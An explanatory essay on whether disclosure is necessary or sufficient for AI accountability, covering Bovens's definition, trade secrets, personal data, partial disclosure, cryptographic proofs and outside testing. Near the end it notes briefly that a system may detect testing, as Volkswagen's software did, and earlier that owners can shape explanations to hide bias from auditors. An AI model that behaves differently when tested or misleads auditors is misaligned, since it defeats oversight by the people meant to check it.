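# Transparency and accountability in AI: whether disclosure is necessary, why it is not sufficient, and what partial disclosure can do

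## What transparency, accountability and secrecy mean

In AI, transparency means that people outside an organisation can obtain information about an AI system, its maker or its use. Accountability means that one party must explain its conduct to another that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The two words appear together in laws, company policies and codes of ethics, and many people use them interchangeably. Disclosure is the act of releasing information, whether to everybody or to one named recipient.

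People who want AI developers (the companies and other bodies that build AI models and systems) to answer for what they do usually start by asking them to disclose more. Developers often reply that some of the information is commercially valuable because rivals lack it, and that some of it describes private individuals. The dispute is partly about how far accountability depends on disclosure, and partly about what to do when full disclosure would harm someone. It is hard to follow without fairly exact definitions of the terms, especially "accountability."

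### Accountability as a relation

"Accountability" began as a bookkeeping word. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens traces it to Norman England, where in 1085 William I required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Now authorities must account to citizens instead. The word's meaning has also broadened so much that it can mean good government in general, and Bovens compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

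Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is a quality people praise in an official or an organisation, though they disagree about what it requires. The mechanism is an arrangement under which somebody can call an actor to account. Bovens's 2007 article defines accountability in this second sense, which is more useful for arguments about disclosure because an outsider can check whether such an arrangement exists.

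That definition requires an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and a forum, the particular person or body to which the actor owes an account. In large organisations, outsiders often struggle to tell who contributed what, which is known as the problem of many hands. Bovens identifies at least five kinds of forum: political forums such as parliaments and voters, courts, administrative bodies such as auditors and ombudsmen, professional peers, and social forums such as interest groups and customers. Each applies its own criteria, so an actor with several forums may satisfy one but not another.

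The actor must be obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The obligation can come from statute or custom, or an organisation can take it on by volunteering for an audit. The definition excludes accounts that the actor may give or withhold as it pleases, and accounts addressed to nobody in particular. Bovens says explicitly that neither propaganda nor simply giving information to the general public counts as accountability.

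Giving an account usually has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did, how, and with what results, and after a failure it normally has to give reasons too. The forum then questions the actor, and may challenge whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, for example by approving the annual accounts or condemning a decision.

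After the forum passes judgement, the actor may face consequences. Scholars have disagreed about whether this belongs in the definition of accountability, since reporting and debate could be enough. Bovens includes it but requires only that consequences be possible, so a forum that approves of everything it examines, and therefore never punishes anyone, can still qualify. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums reward good conduct and because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without formal power to punish. Consequences include fines, damages and a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it.

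Accountability differs from control, consultation and transparency. Control is broader, since a superior can control a subordinate by giving orders, without either explaining anything to the other. Consultation happens before a decision, whereas accountability mostly concerns decisions already made. Bovens considers transparency insufficient for accountability because information can be open to all without any specific forum scrutinising it.

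Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but writers on AI have adopted the definition with few changes. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, shortens it to a forum that can request information from an agent, discuss it with the agent and sanction the agent. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, treats the standards the forum judges by as a separate element. *Accountability Capture* (2025) focuses on records, meaning the logs and documents an actor uses to put together an account. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, points out that records do little for accountability if everyone ignores them. Kroll also insists that whoever answers must be capable of bearing responsibility, so a person or a body such as a company has to give the account even when it is about software.

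### A lender that refuses loans

Suppose a lender uses a statistical model to decide on loan applications. The model scores each applicant on income, employment history, postcode and past repayments, and the lender refuses everyone who scores below a fixed threshold. A woman applies and the lender turns her down. A month later, the lender publishes a ten-page document on its website that lists the model's inputs, explains in general terms how the score works and gives refusal rates by district. The lender refuses 40 per cent of applicants from the east of the city and 20 per cent of those from the west.

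The document partly identifies the actor. Readers learn that the lender uses a model and, if the document adds that a software firm built it, that two organisations contributed to the refusals. The document also covers much of the informing stage, since nobody outside the lender knew the district figures before.

The document provides less justification, because it reports the gap between east and west without giving a reason for it. Incomes may differ, or the model may be using postcodes in a way the lender could not defend. Readers will wonder whether the lender tried the model without postcodes, but it has no duty to answer them. It also published the document voluntarily and may choose not to next year. A statute requiring the document would oblige the lender to inform people, though it might still not have to explain its figures to anyone.

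Questioning, judgement and consequences are still missing. Anyone may read the document and form an opinion of the lender, but no particular body has received it as an account, and none has to reach a finding. If the woman thinks the refusal was unfair, she can quote the ten pages in a complaint, but she has nowhere to take it.

If the same document goes to a banking regulator that can summon the lender's managers, demand the missing test and impose a fine, every element of accountability is present. In an intermediate case, a newspaper reads the published version and runs a story about the eastern districts, which prompts the regulator to open a case. Publication is not itself accountability here, but it leads to it. Much of the disagreement about disclosure is about how often this happens.

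How much the lender would have to reveal depends partly on the standard that the forum applies. In credit scoring, which Kroll uses as an example, a forum might ask whether the score predicts default accurately, and equally well for different groups. It might also ask whether the lender could defend its use of the score in litigation, or whether the resulting distribution of credit is just. Test results might be enough to establish accuracy, but deciding whether the distribution is just would require information about who ends up without loans and a judgement about what lenders owe them.

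The words "necessary" and "sufficient" have strict meanings in this debate. Disclosure is necessary for accountability if there can be no accountability without it. A regulator that held a lender to account without any release of information about its model, for instance by sending in invented applications and comparing the answers, would show that disclosure is not necessary. Disclosure is sufficient if it is enough by itself to produce accountability. A lender that published everything and still faced no questions or consequences would show that it is not sufficient. The two claims are independent, so a person can hold both, either or neither.

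### Who receives the information

Every disclosure has a recipient, even if it is the whole world. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which covers governments' public registers of their algorithms, discusses the idea that transparency is something one party gives to another. How useful a disclosure is can depend on who receives it. Aula and Erkkilä (2024) note in *AI and transparency* that developers, users, regulators and the general public have different reasons for dealing with AI systems and need different things from transparency.

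The lender disclosed the document to everyone by putting it on its website. Journalists, researchers and campaigners can use it without asking permission, and so can competitors. Reading it doesn't give any of them power over the lender.

A regulator or a court, by contrast, can often demand material that the lender would never publish and can impose consequences for what it finds. Courts can also keep that material from spreading, for example through a protective order, which restricts who may see a document during a lawsuit. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), the order may let only the opposing party's lawyers or experts see trade secrets, or may let everyone involved in the trial see them but exclude journalists and the public.

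An outside reviewer is a person or organisation, independent of the developer, that sees non-public material to assess it. The lender might let a university team examine the model and a sample of past decisions under a promise of confidentiality. The team could question the lender's staff and reach a judgement, but any consequences would usually depend on somebody else, much as they do for the audit offices in Bovens's account.

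The affected person, here the woman whom the lender refused, mostly wants to know which data the lender held on her, what score she received and what counted against her. With that information she can correct a mistake or contest the decision. She cannot tell from her own refusal whether the lender treats the eastern districts worse than the western ones, because that requires comparing thousands of other people's cases.

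Writers disagree about which audience disclosure should serve first. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* treats disclosure to the public as the "gold standard" for decision-making systems and recommends disclosing to other audiences as well. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* reports a proposal from critics in government and academia to shift effort from informing citizens to informing oversight authorities and watchdogs, which are better able to understand what they receive. A disclosure regime can also give different audiences different information. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) suggests reserving demographic data for auditors and agencies while giving users other information.

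### Trade secrets and personal data

Much of what developers and others want to keep from the public falls into two legal categories that otherwise have little in common.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive, sets three conditions, all of which the information must meet:

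- People who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get at it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, this wording follows Article 39.2 of TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property. American federal law is similar. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) requires that the owner take reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that the information have independent economic value because it is not generally known. It expressly covers formulas, methods, processes and code. The exact weights inside the lender's model could qualify under either text, but the ten pages published on its website could not.

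Trade secret law protects the advantage a business gains from knowing something its rivals do not, which preserves the incentive to invest in discovering such things. It forbids theft and breach of confidence, but it does not stop a rival from independently discovering and using the same method. The European Union's trade secrets directive also does not override laws that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, to the public or the authorities for reasons of public interest.

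The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data in Chapter I, *General provisions*, as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, meaning a human being and not a company. *What is personal data?*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, gives names, addresses and health records as examples. Identification can be indirect. If the lender deletes the names from its loan records but leaves each applicant's postcode, employer and date of birth, an acquaintance could probably still pick out the woman's entry, so it would still be personal data.

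Data protection law protects the person the data describes, whoever holds it, and the GDPR describes that protection as a fundamental right. A lender can give up its own trade secrets but not its applicants' rights. A customer database can be both a trade secret and personal data, since it may be valuable to the company that compiled it and also contain facts about individuals.

The European definition of personal data is in dispute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to digital law that would narrow it, so that data would not necessarily count as personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. White reported on 22 October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the Council, which represents the member states, had agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition. The European Parliament had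 not settled its position by then.

### Forms of partial disclosure

When a trade secret or personal data stands in the way of full publication, the holder can still release some of the information, or release all of it to only some people. Either course is partial disclosure. It takes five main forms, which the lender could use singly or together:

- In a summary, the lender publishes a general description of its model and of the data behind it in place of the underlying material.
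- By redaction, the lender publishes an internal document, such as its own review of the model's errors, after removing certain passages.
- Under inspection by a few, the lender shows the full material to a regulator, a court or an outside reviewer, who must keep it confidential.
- With protected statistics, the lender publishes figures about groups of applicants, having first blurred or altered them so that readers cannot work out facts about any one person.
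- With a proof, the lender publishes cryptographic evidence that a particular statement is true, for example that it applied the same model to every applicant, and in a zero-knowledge proof that evidence reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

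## The view that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient

The choice between a summary, a redacted document and a confidential inspection matters only if disclosure contributes to accountability. Many people who write about AI think disclosure is necessary but not sufficient. They argue that a forum needs information to hold anyone to account, but must still use that information. The two claims need separate defences because they rest on different evidence, and because some of the best arguments that disclosure is insufficient come from people who doubt that it is always necessary.

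### Why disclosure is not enough

People who demand openness often assume that seeing a system makes it possible to understand and therefore govern it. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) calls this the transparency ideal and lists ten limits to it, drawing on the history of open government as well as on software.

Several limits of disclosure appear only after the information is out. Exposure works mainly by shaming, which has little effect on organisations that do not depend on public approval. Data brokers, the companies that buy and sell personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness, partly because information in their market is often impossible to trace to its source. If misconduct continues after it becomes public, people may grow more cynical. Publication also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and compare organisations. The woman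 whom the lender refused would have to work out from ten pages whether her postcode had counted against her, then do the same for every other lender in town. Ananny and Crawford also found little good empirical evidence that openness reliably wins trust.

An organisation can also comply with a duty to disclose while defeating its purpose, for example by printing all its records and hiding the incriminating page among hundreds of reams of paper. Tobacco and drug companies have used openly available scientific data to keep producing alternative explanations for the harm their products do. Professionals have their own reasons to withhold information, because full openness would show how much their work relies on tacit judgement rather than the approved rules.

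Even a capable reader may learn very little from an honest disclosure. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, and other companies' cameras failed on dark-skinned or Asian faces, the engineers had complete access to the systems but could not say precisely where the errors arose. Published code, training data and test data would describe a system at only one moment, and the description would soon be out of date if the system kept learning from its users. This is the hardest problem on the list, because neither clearer disclosures nor more capable readers would solve it. Developers can still be held accountable, though. A forum that cannot learn why the photo app failed can ask what testing Google did before release, and Ananny and Crawford themselves suggest asking whether anyone should build such a system at all.

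Two of the ten limits give weaker support to the view that disclosure is not sufficient, because they are good reasons for partial disclosure but don't show that disclosure fails to produce accountability. One is that disclosure can hurt people, as it would have hurt those who ran the Underground Railroad, the secret network that helped people escape slavery in the United States. The other is that arguments about disclosure often offer a false choice between total secrecy and total openness. Edward Snowden, for example, did neither when he passed his surveillance documents to selected journalists instead of publishing the whole collection.

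Ananny and Crawford conclude that looking inside a system is "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient", and that accountability requires looking across it, at the people and institutions around the code. They also allow that a forum may need access to code in some cases, so they leave open whether disclosure is necessary.

*Transparency ≠ Accountability* (2016), which the technology researcher danah boyd adapted from remarks for a roundtable in the European Parliament, gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that entered the encryption software OpenSSL in 2011 and was not identified until 2014. Hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on OpenSSL, its source code was public, and thousands of skilled computer scientists worked with it. Everybody agreed on what it was supposed to do, and many businesses had a financial stake in it. The example shows that publishing code does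 not guarantee that flaws will be detected, but it is limited evidence about accountability. boyd does not compare OpenSSL with closed software, where outsiders might have taken even longer to find the flaw, and nobody in this case was refusing to answer questions.

boyd's argument about Facebook's News Feed is stronger. The feed ranks posts for each user by comparing that user's behaviour with everyone else's, so people can learn almost nothing from the ranking code without the data, and handing over the data would violate users' privacy. She treats this as a reason to stop expecting much from algorithmic transparency, but it is at least as good a reason to let a few inspectors see the code and data together.

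She also points out that a forum needs a standard before it can judge anything. It must decide, for example, whether it is fairer to give everybody the same opportunity or to correct existing inequality. American employment law defines equal opportunity fairly clearly, and a group of computer scientists used that definition to adjust the training data for hiring software so that the software could not infer race or gender from other details. Where nobody has settled what fairness requires, a forum could have every file and still not know what to conclude. boyd's support for the combined view is also partial, because she says she is "not so sure" that accountability needs algorithmic transparency.

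Somebody also has to read what the developer releases. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people who are informed, interested and willing to find fault. They draw on two and a half years of fieldwork covering eight models in government and the analytics industry. One was the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could examine. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people contested the results less because the model was open. If they were right, publication reduced scrutiny by giving the impression that scrutiny had already happened, but people may have had other reasons for not objecting.

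The United States Congressional Budget Office examined a second model, Pensim2. It was well placed to do so because it used the same technique, a simulation that follows a population of individuals over time, but for that reason it was unlikely to ask whether the technique was a good one. Reviewers with the necessary expertise can lack independence, particularly in a field with few experts. Even the people who build a model may not fully understand it. One of Pensim2's developers told the researchers that he or she had no idea how some of the model's parameters had come about. A review also takes far longer than the model takes to run, and a new version may replace the old one before the reviewers finish.

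Governments could build a critical audience where none exists. *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* (Meehan, 2023) responds to a United States Senate hearing at which senators and witnesses from industry and academia all asked for transparency. Meehan argues that disclosure laws appeal to legislators of both parties because they are cheap and leave the public and the market to punish bad conduct. She wants any such law backed by a funded agency, audits by independent researchers, and financial penalties for companies and the individuals who run them. These measures would add the questioning and consequences that Bovens's definition requires and publication alone does not provide.

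### Why a forum cannot do without it

Disclosure is of little use without a critical audience, but that audience also needs something to examine. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) develop this point into a full argument that disclosure is necessary. They accept that it is insufficient, but think writers such as Ananny and Crawford wrongly blame it for failing to control conduct, when its purpose is to make conduct visible. In their view, if nobody uses the information, the fault lies with the courts, parliaments and regulators that should have used it.

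The main example comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a learning algorithm to help assess childcare benefit claims. The algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. When victims challenged the system, officials told them they could not access the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

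The officials could have offered an explanation instead, and much current work on AI transparency aims to produce explanations. Busuioc and colleagues consider explanations a poor substitute for disclosure. They distinguish disclosure, which gives outsiders the documents, data or code, from communication, in which the holder describes material that stays hidden. The European Central Bank chose communication when it came under pressure to be more open. It argued that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, which left the bank in control of what it revealed.

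Their argument has five steps:

1. To hold an actor to account, a forum must judge the actor's conduct.
2. A forum cannot judge conduct without accurate and reliable information about it.
3. The organisation that develops or uses an AI system holds most of that information, and has an interest in how the system appears.
4. When an interested party chooses and writes the explanation, nobody else can check it without the underlying material, such as the model, its source code and its training data.
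5. Accountability therefore requires disclosure of the underlying material, at least to an independent public authority.

The first step follows from Bovens's definition, so anyone who denies it is usually using a different definition of accountability. If a law made the lender compensate everyone it wrongly refused, however careful it had been, the lender would pay without anyone examining its conduct. Under Bovens's definition, this is compensation rather than accountability, although the difference may not matter to the woman who receives the money.

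The second step is also hard to deny, but it establishes only that a forum needs information. That information can come from people a system has harmed, from an employee who leaks it, or from tests the forum runs itself. The claim that the forum needs the developer's own material depends on the later steps.

The Netherlands Court of Auditors found that ministries which outsourced their algorithms knew little about them. When the auditors asked about the quality of an algorithm, the responsible minister referred them to the supplier. So the public body that has to account for an algorithm may be unable to do so. The developer may be unable to as well. Ananny and Crawford's photo engineers had all the material and still lacked the answer, and disclosure from a developer in that position would mostly leave others without it too.

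The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. The usual way to explain a complex model is to build a simpler one that imitates its behaviour. The simpler model may weight the inputs differently than the original does, or use different inputs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Busuioc and colleagues quote, observes that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original.

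The explainer can also choose among several true explanations. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change in her circumstances would have produced a different result. The lender could tell the woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned 3,000 more a year. It might also be true that it would have approved the loan if she had lived in the west of the city. A lender worried about a discrimination claim will give her the first explanation, and she has no way of knowing that the second exists. Researchers have also shown that a model's owner can design its explanations to hide bias from outside auditors.

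A critic would deny this premise. A regulator can test what the lender told the woman without inspecting the model. It can submit her application again with the higher income, then with her real income and a western postcode, and compare the answers. Kroll and co-authors, whom Busuioc and colleagues quote as opponents, hold that other techniques from computer science often make disclosing source code unnecessary.

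The reply relies on the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American criminal courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Journalists and computer scientists have since examined and partly reconstructed the program, but without the model they could not determine whether it was biased. Busuioc and colleagues conclude from this work that "COMPAS may still be biased, but we can't tell".

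The COMPAS case supports both sides. Outsiders raised a serious alarm without seeing inside the model, so disclosing it was not necessary to start the process, though it may have been necessary to finish it. How far the fourth step holds seems to depend on whether the forum is asking about results or about design and intent. Outside tests or records of past decisions can show whether a lender refuses eastern applicants twice as often, but no number of test applications will show whether the lender used postcodes because it knew they would stand in for something else.

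Outside testing also depends partly on the developer's tolerance. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), AI companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research on their systems, so independent testers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. A university team or a newspaper might face these risks, but a regulator with statutory powers would not.

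The fifth step doesn't specify who should see the material. The draft of the European Union's AI Act let supervisory authorities request a system's training data and, where they needed it, its source code. Busuioc and colleagues thought even this access, which looks like the disclosure the argument calls for, was inadequate. The authorities would have few staff, would learn of most malfunctions from the companies themselves, and would have to keep what they found confidential. Such an authority needs what Busuioc and colleagues call "fire alarms": journalists, academics and campaigners who spot trouble and alert a body with the power to act. These groups can do this much better when they have public information.

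This last claim is separate from the five steps and easier to dispute, because people who have been harmed can report it without any published documents. The Dutch data protection authority and a parliamentary committee both reported on the childcare affair in 2020. The draft Act gave affected people no way to complain to the authorities, which made the gap in Europe look worse. The adopted Act includes a right to complain, as Bommasani and colleagues note.

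Busuioc and colleagues also address the problem that people may see a model without understanding it. They argue that for many public tasks, governments can choose models simple enough for people to read directly. They cite research finding no evidence that such models predict less accurately than opaque ones in criminal justice. Governments can also refuse to buy from suppliers who insist on secrecy. This approach works for a score that combines a few dozen facts about a defendant or a borrower, but it offers little help with systems built on very large neural networks. For those, they fall back on disclosure of the source code and the choices made in design and training.

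One standard argument against opening a system is that people might cheat it once they know how it works. *Reclaiming transparency* replies, again borrowing from Rudin, that a well-designed system makes cheating harmless. A borrower who "games" a credit score by clearing her overdraft has become a better borrower. The systems most open to abuse rely on poor proxies, such as water use as a sign of benefit fraud. This seems right about credit scores, but it assumes that designers can always find a measure that people cannot fake.

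### A weaker claim about necessity

One can accept that some disclosure is necessary without agreeing that it has to include the model. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article first published in 2019, Katyal (2026) writes that "accountability is impossible without some forms of transparency". She then quotes the legal scholar Anupam Chander, who asks for openness about a system's inputs and outputs instead of its design.

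This version withstands the objection about testing from outside, since testers want a record of inputs and outputs. But few people would disagree with it. "Some forms" could mean a copy of the model or a table of refusal rates, and Katyal does not say in that sentence how much is enough. Her examples are more useful because they show why companies may not supply even the modest forms unless forced to.

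In 2005 North Carolina required makers of electronic voting machines to place their source code in escrow with an agent approved by the state's elections board. This is about the most limited form of disclosure, since only one trusted holder receives the code. The manufacturer Diebold refused, fought the requirement in court and eventually left the state without revealing its code. The law still kept North Carolina from relying on a supplier whose code its agent could not inspect, which may matter more for an election than obtaining the code.

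Katyal also describes a paradox in which outsiders cannot tell whether a company's software legally qualifies as a trade secret without inspecting the code, but inspecting it might destroy the secrecy. Courts have tended to defer to companies, which therefore assert trade secrecy whether or not their code would qualify. In one case over breathalyser software, the supposedly secret code turned out to consist mostly of general algorithms. This gives narrow but solid support to the claim that disclosure is necessary, because someone independent has to see the material even to decide whether it should be withheld from everyone else.

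Information can come out without the developer's consent. Katyal, who doubted that American legislators would act, puts much of her hope in employees who report wrongdoing, and points to a 2016 federal statute that gives them some protection when they reveal trade secrets. Her leading example is Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements when he described how the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed. Such a leak is still a disclosure, so it fits the view that accountability requires disclosure. But accountability cannot reliably depend on leaks, because they require an insider who knows about the wrongdoing and is willing to take the risk.

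### How California adopted both halves

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models and asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on governing the technology. The resulting report, by Bommasani and colleagues, came out in June 2025 and says that transparency "provides the necessary foundation for accountability, but it is often insufficient". The word "often" makes this slightly milder than the strict claim that disclosure is never enough by itself.

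Their main historical evidence is tobacco. By the 1950s independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies still paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. In 1966 the United States government required a one-line warning on cigarette packets that smoking "may be hazardous" to health, after the industry had lobbied against anything stronger. Lawsuits later exposed the internal documents, and a 1998 settlement led to payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

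The tobacco story supports the claim that disclosure is insufficient more clearly than the claim that it is necessary. Independent evidence was public for decades while the companies cast doubt on it, which is good reason to think that publication alone does not lead to accountability. But the courts obtained the companies' documents because people were already suing, so the forum came before the disclosure. Disclosure may well be necessary at some point, but a government can start asking questions without it. Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that they are not attributing the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers.

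Bommasani and colleagues add that disclosure is insufficient even when developers act in good faith, because developers can disclose only what they know. The technology is new and spreading quickly, and its makers do not fully understand its risks. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want outside evaluators, who are more numerous and varied than any company's staff, and legal protection for both evaluators and whistleblowers. They also want a system for reporting harm after a model's release. They report that 14 major developers scored an average of 31 per cent on a 2024 index for openness about how they reduce risks, and 15 per cent for openness about the effects of their models in use.

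A governor would not find any of this attractive if it meant publishing personal data and commercial secrets. The authors say that the "vast majority" of the information they want would not undermine privacy, and name two possible exceptions, companies' internal training data and detailed records of use. They make no similar claim about trade secrets. Instead, they propose that developers publish what their competitors already know, with little or no loss to themselves, and give more sensitive material to the government, provided that the government can keep it safe. They argue that because companies' disclosure practices are still immature, companies can reveal more before openness seriously conflicts with other interests.

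The proposal on trade secrets is hard to apply because an outsider usually cannot tell what a company's competitors know. If a developer says that its rivals would learn something from a document, only the developer and those rivals know enough to dispute the claim.

The claim about privacy is plausible for what California would ask developers to publish, such as how they obtain data, test models and address risks. But most of that is companies' accounts of their own practices, which Busuioc and colleagues call communication. Checking these accounts may require comparing them with the training data or the records of use, the two places where Bommasani and colleagues concede that privacy could be at stake. They would leave the checking to outside evaluators and, for some material, to the government. Under this arrangement, publication poses little risk to privacy partly because the more sensitive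 disclosures go to a smaller audience.

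## The view that disclosure is neither necessary nor sufficient

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) challenged the view, which they saw as dominant among legal scholars, that transparency would solve the problems of automated decisions. Eight years later, California's advisers called transparency the foundation of accountability.

The article *Accountable Algorithms* states that "disclosure of source code is often neither necessary" nor sufficient to demonstrate that a process is fair. This is narrower than a general case against disclosure. It covers only source code, the instructions that programmers write, and "often" allows for exceptions. Demonstrating that a process is fair is also only part of holding someone to account for it. In a talk with the same title, Kroll extends the claim to the data underlying a system but keeps the "often".

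### What source code leaves out

Suppose the lender published its source code. If programmers had written the scoring rule by hand, an expert could probably find the threshold and the penalty for each missed payment. But if the lender uses machine learning, the program derives the rule from past loans, so the code shows how the program learns but might not show how heavily the model weighs postcodes.

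Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X (formerly Twitter), said in 2023 that publishing its code would let any interested person work out, with reasonable accuracy, what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the roughly 615,000 lines that X had released by late 2025 and found 13 places where the code depends on something missing from the release. The models that score posts run elsewhere, and the 30 weights that combine their predictions are all set to zero in the public version; X supplies the real values privately. So a reader can learn that the ranking model takes account of an author's paid blue checkmark, but not whether the checkmark raises the author's score. The audit does not cover a rewritten version that X published in January 2026.

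This supports Kroll and colleagues' claim that disclosure is not sufficient, but it is also a reason to disclose more. Bekavac and Mayer consider releasing code necessary for an audit, and they list what else X would have to release, including the weights in use and the prompts it gives its language model.

Kroll and colleagues use tax audits to show that some doubts would remain even after disclosure. A tax authority may choose whom to audit by looking for signs that past evaders had in common. If it published those signs, evaders would avoid them, and the signs would no longer help identify evaders. Publishing the criteria for selecting airline passengers for extra screening would create the same problem. Even if an audited taxpayer could read the whole rule, she still wouldn't know whether it had selected her or an official had singled her out on a whim, which is her main question.

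Authorities often add chance to these selections so that nobody can be sure of escaping, but the randomness also makes abuse harder to detect. If the rule gives a taxpayer a one in a hundred chance of being selected, an official with a grudge can pick him deliberately and claim the selection was random. The official can also rerun the program thousands of times in a few minutes and keep a run that selects the taxpayer.

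### Procedural regularity

Kroll and colleagues want decision-makers to prove that they applied the same announced rule to everyone, and that they did not design the rule to disadvantage a particular person. They call this procedural regularity, and relate it to the American constitutional guarantee of due process. It has four parts:

- The decision-maker used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
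- A reviewer who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controlled any random numbers that the rule used.

A tax authority can keep its audit rule secret and still prove that it followed a rule fixed in advance. It would first publish a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope containing the rule, and later a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule produced its decisions. If someone challenged an audit, a court could order the authority to reveal the rule.

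The main example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department grants 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. In the lottery for fiscal year 2012, programming errors and lax management led the department to announce incorrect results. Some applicants suspect that the department favours certain people, and winners may face reprisals at home from those who think they won by secretly working for the United States. Publishing the code would not settle these suspicions, because the software appeared to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who reran it would get different winners. The department could not publish the list of applicants either, because many of them don't want others to know that they applied.

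Under the proposed redesign, the department would commit in advance to its software and its list of applications. Outside organisations would help choose the random number that starts the draw. The department would then publish a proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications, had produced the announced winners.

An applicant could check this without seeing the code or anyone else's application. But the plan Kroll and colleagues describe still has an oversight body examine the code to confirm that it does what the immigration statute requires, so even their own example involves disclosing source code, though not to the public. They also acknowledge that it is harder to prove that the department added no invented applicants.

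Procedural regularity is also a modest standard. A lender that refused everyone from the eastern districts would satisfy it. Kroll and colleagues say that it does not guarantee good policy. They suggest that the same techniques could prove further properties, such as that an applicant's credit score would be the same if her gender were reversed, but somebody would have to decide which properties to demand.

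They also don't want overseers to take a developer's word for anything. They cite a radiation therapy machine that went into use based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug let it give unsafe doses, which led to six accidents and three deaths. They object to treating the release of code as evidence of good behaviour when better evidence is available.

### Liability for harm

A government could also hold someone liable when software does harm, without regulating the software itself. Kroll and colleagues do not advocate any particular liability regime, but Stapp (2018) supports one in *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, on a report by Joshua New and Daniel Castro. He agrees with them that the operator, meaning the organisation that uses a system, should be primarily liable for significant harm to consumers. He argues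 that people can observe an outcome without understanding the model behind it, and that forcing companies to reveal their models would expose expensive research to theft and make it easier for websites to manipulate search rankings.

In this scheme, operators also have a duty to adopt proper controls. If a penalty depends on whether they did, the regulator has to find out what controls they had, and operators hold most of that information. Stapp himself allows that important decisions by complex systems might require error analysis or proof of procedural regularity.

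Strict liability, under which the operator pays however careful it was, comes closer to removing the need for disclosure. It gives the operator a reason to investigate its own system, and the court need not ask whether the fault lay in the design or the data. The court must still know that the system caused harm, who operated it and how much compensation is due. Someone injured in a collision with a driverless car can supply much of this information herself. But the woman whom the lender refused may not know that a model made the decision, and the refusal wronged her only if she should have had the loan. To show that, she needs information about how the lender treated similar applicants and a standard for who deserves credit.

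The cause may become relevant again when several parties are involved. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists design flaws, biased training data, unforeseen interactions and misuse by the user as possible causes of a failure, which outsiders may be unable to tell apart. An operator that has paid a victim may sue the developer to recover the money, and the court hearing that suit will want to know which of them caused the failure.

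Bekavac and Mayer explain that American and European law largely protect platforms from liability for what their users post, but in their view this protection does not cover a platform's own design decisions. In 2023, the US Supreme Court declined to decide whether the American protection covers algorithmic recommendations. If it does not, someone who sues X over harmful posts will need evidence that X's ranking contributed to the harm, and much of that evidence is in the parts of the system that X has not released.

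Strict liability can compensate people despite little disclosure when the harm is visible and the operator is easy to identify, even if compensation is not accountability in Bovens's sense.

### Testing from outside

In black-box testing, outsiders submit inputs to a system and study the outputs without seeing its internal workings. The method is older than AI. In a 1991 study that Kroll and colleagues cite, Ian Ayres found that car dealers offered women and minorities worse prices than white men who used the same negotiating strategy. The study did not need the dealers to disclose how they set prices. Researchers have since tested commercial facial-analysis software in much the same way.

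Kroll and colleagues call black-box testing the least powerful method available, although it needs little from the developer. A system may accept far more possible inputs than anyone can test, and may treat an untested input differently from a nearly identical one that was tested. Tests also reveal little about causes. One study they discuss showed that changing a user's stated gender changed which job advertisements the user saw, but could not establish why. A system may even detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's engine software did when it defeated emissions checks.

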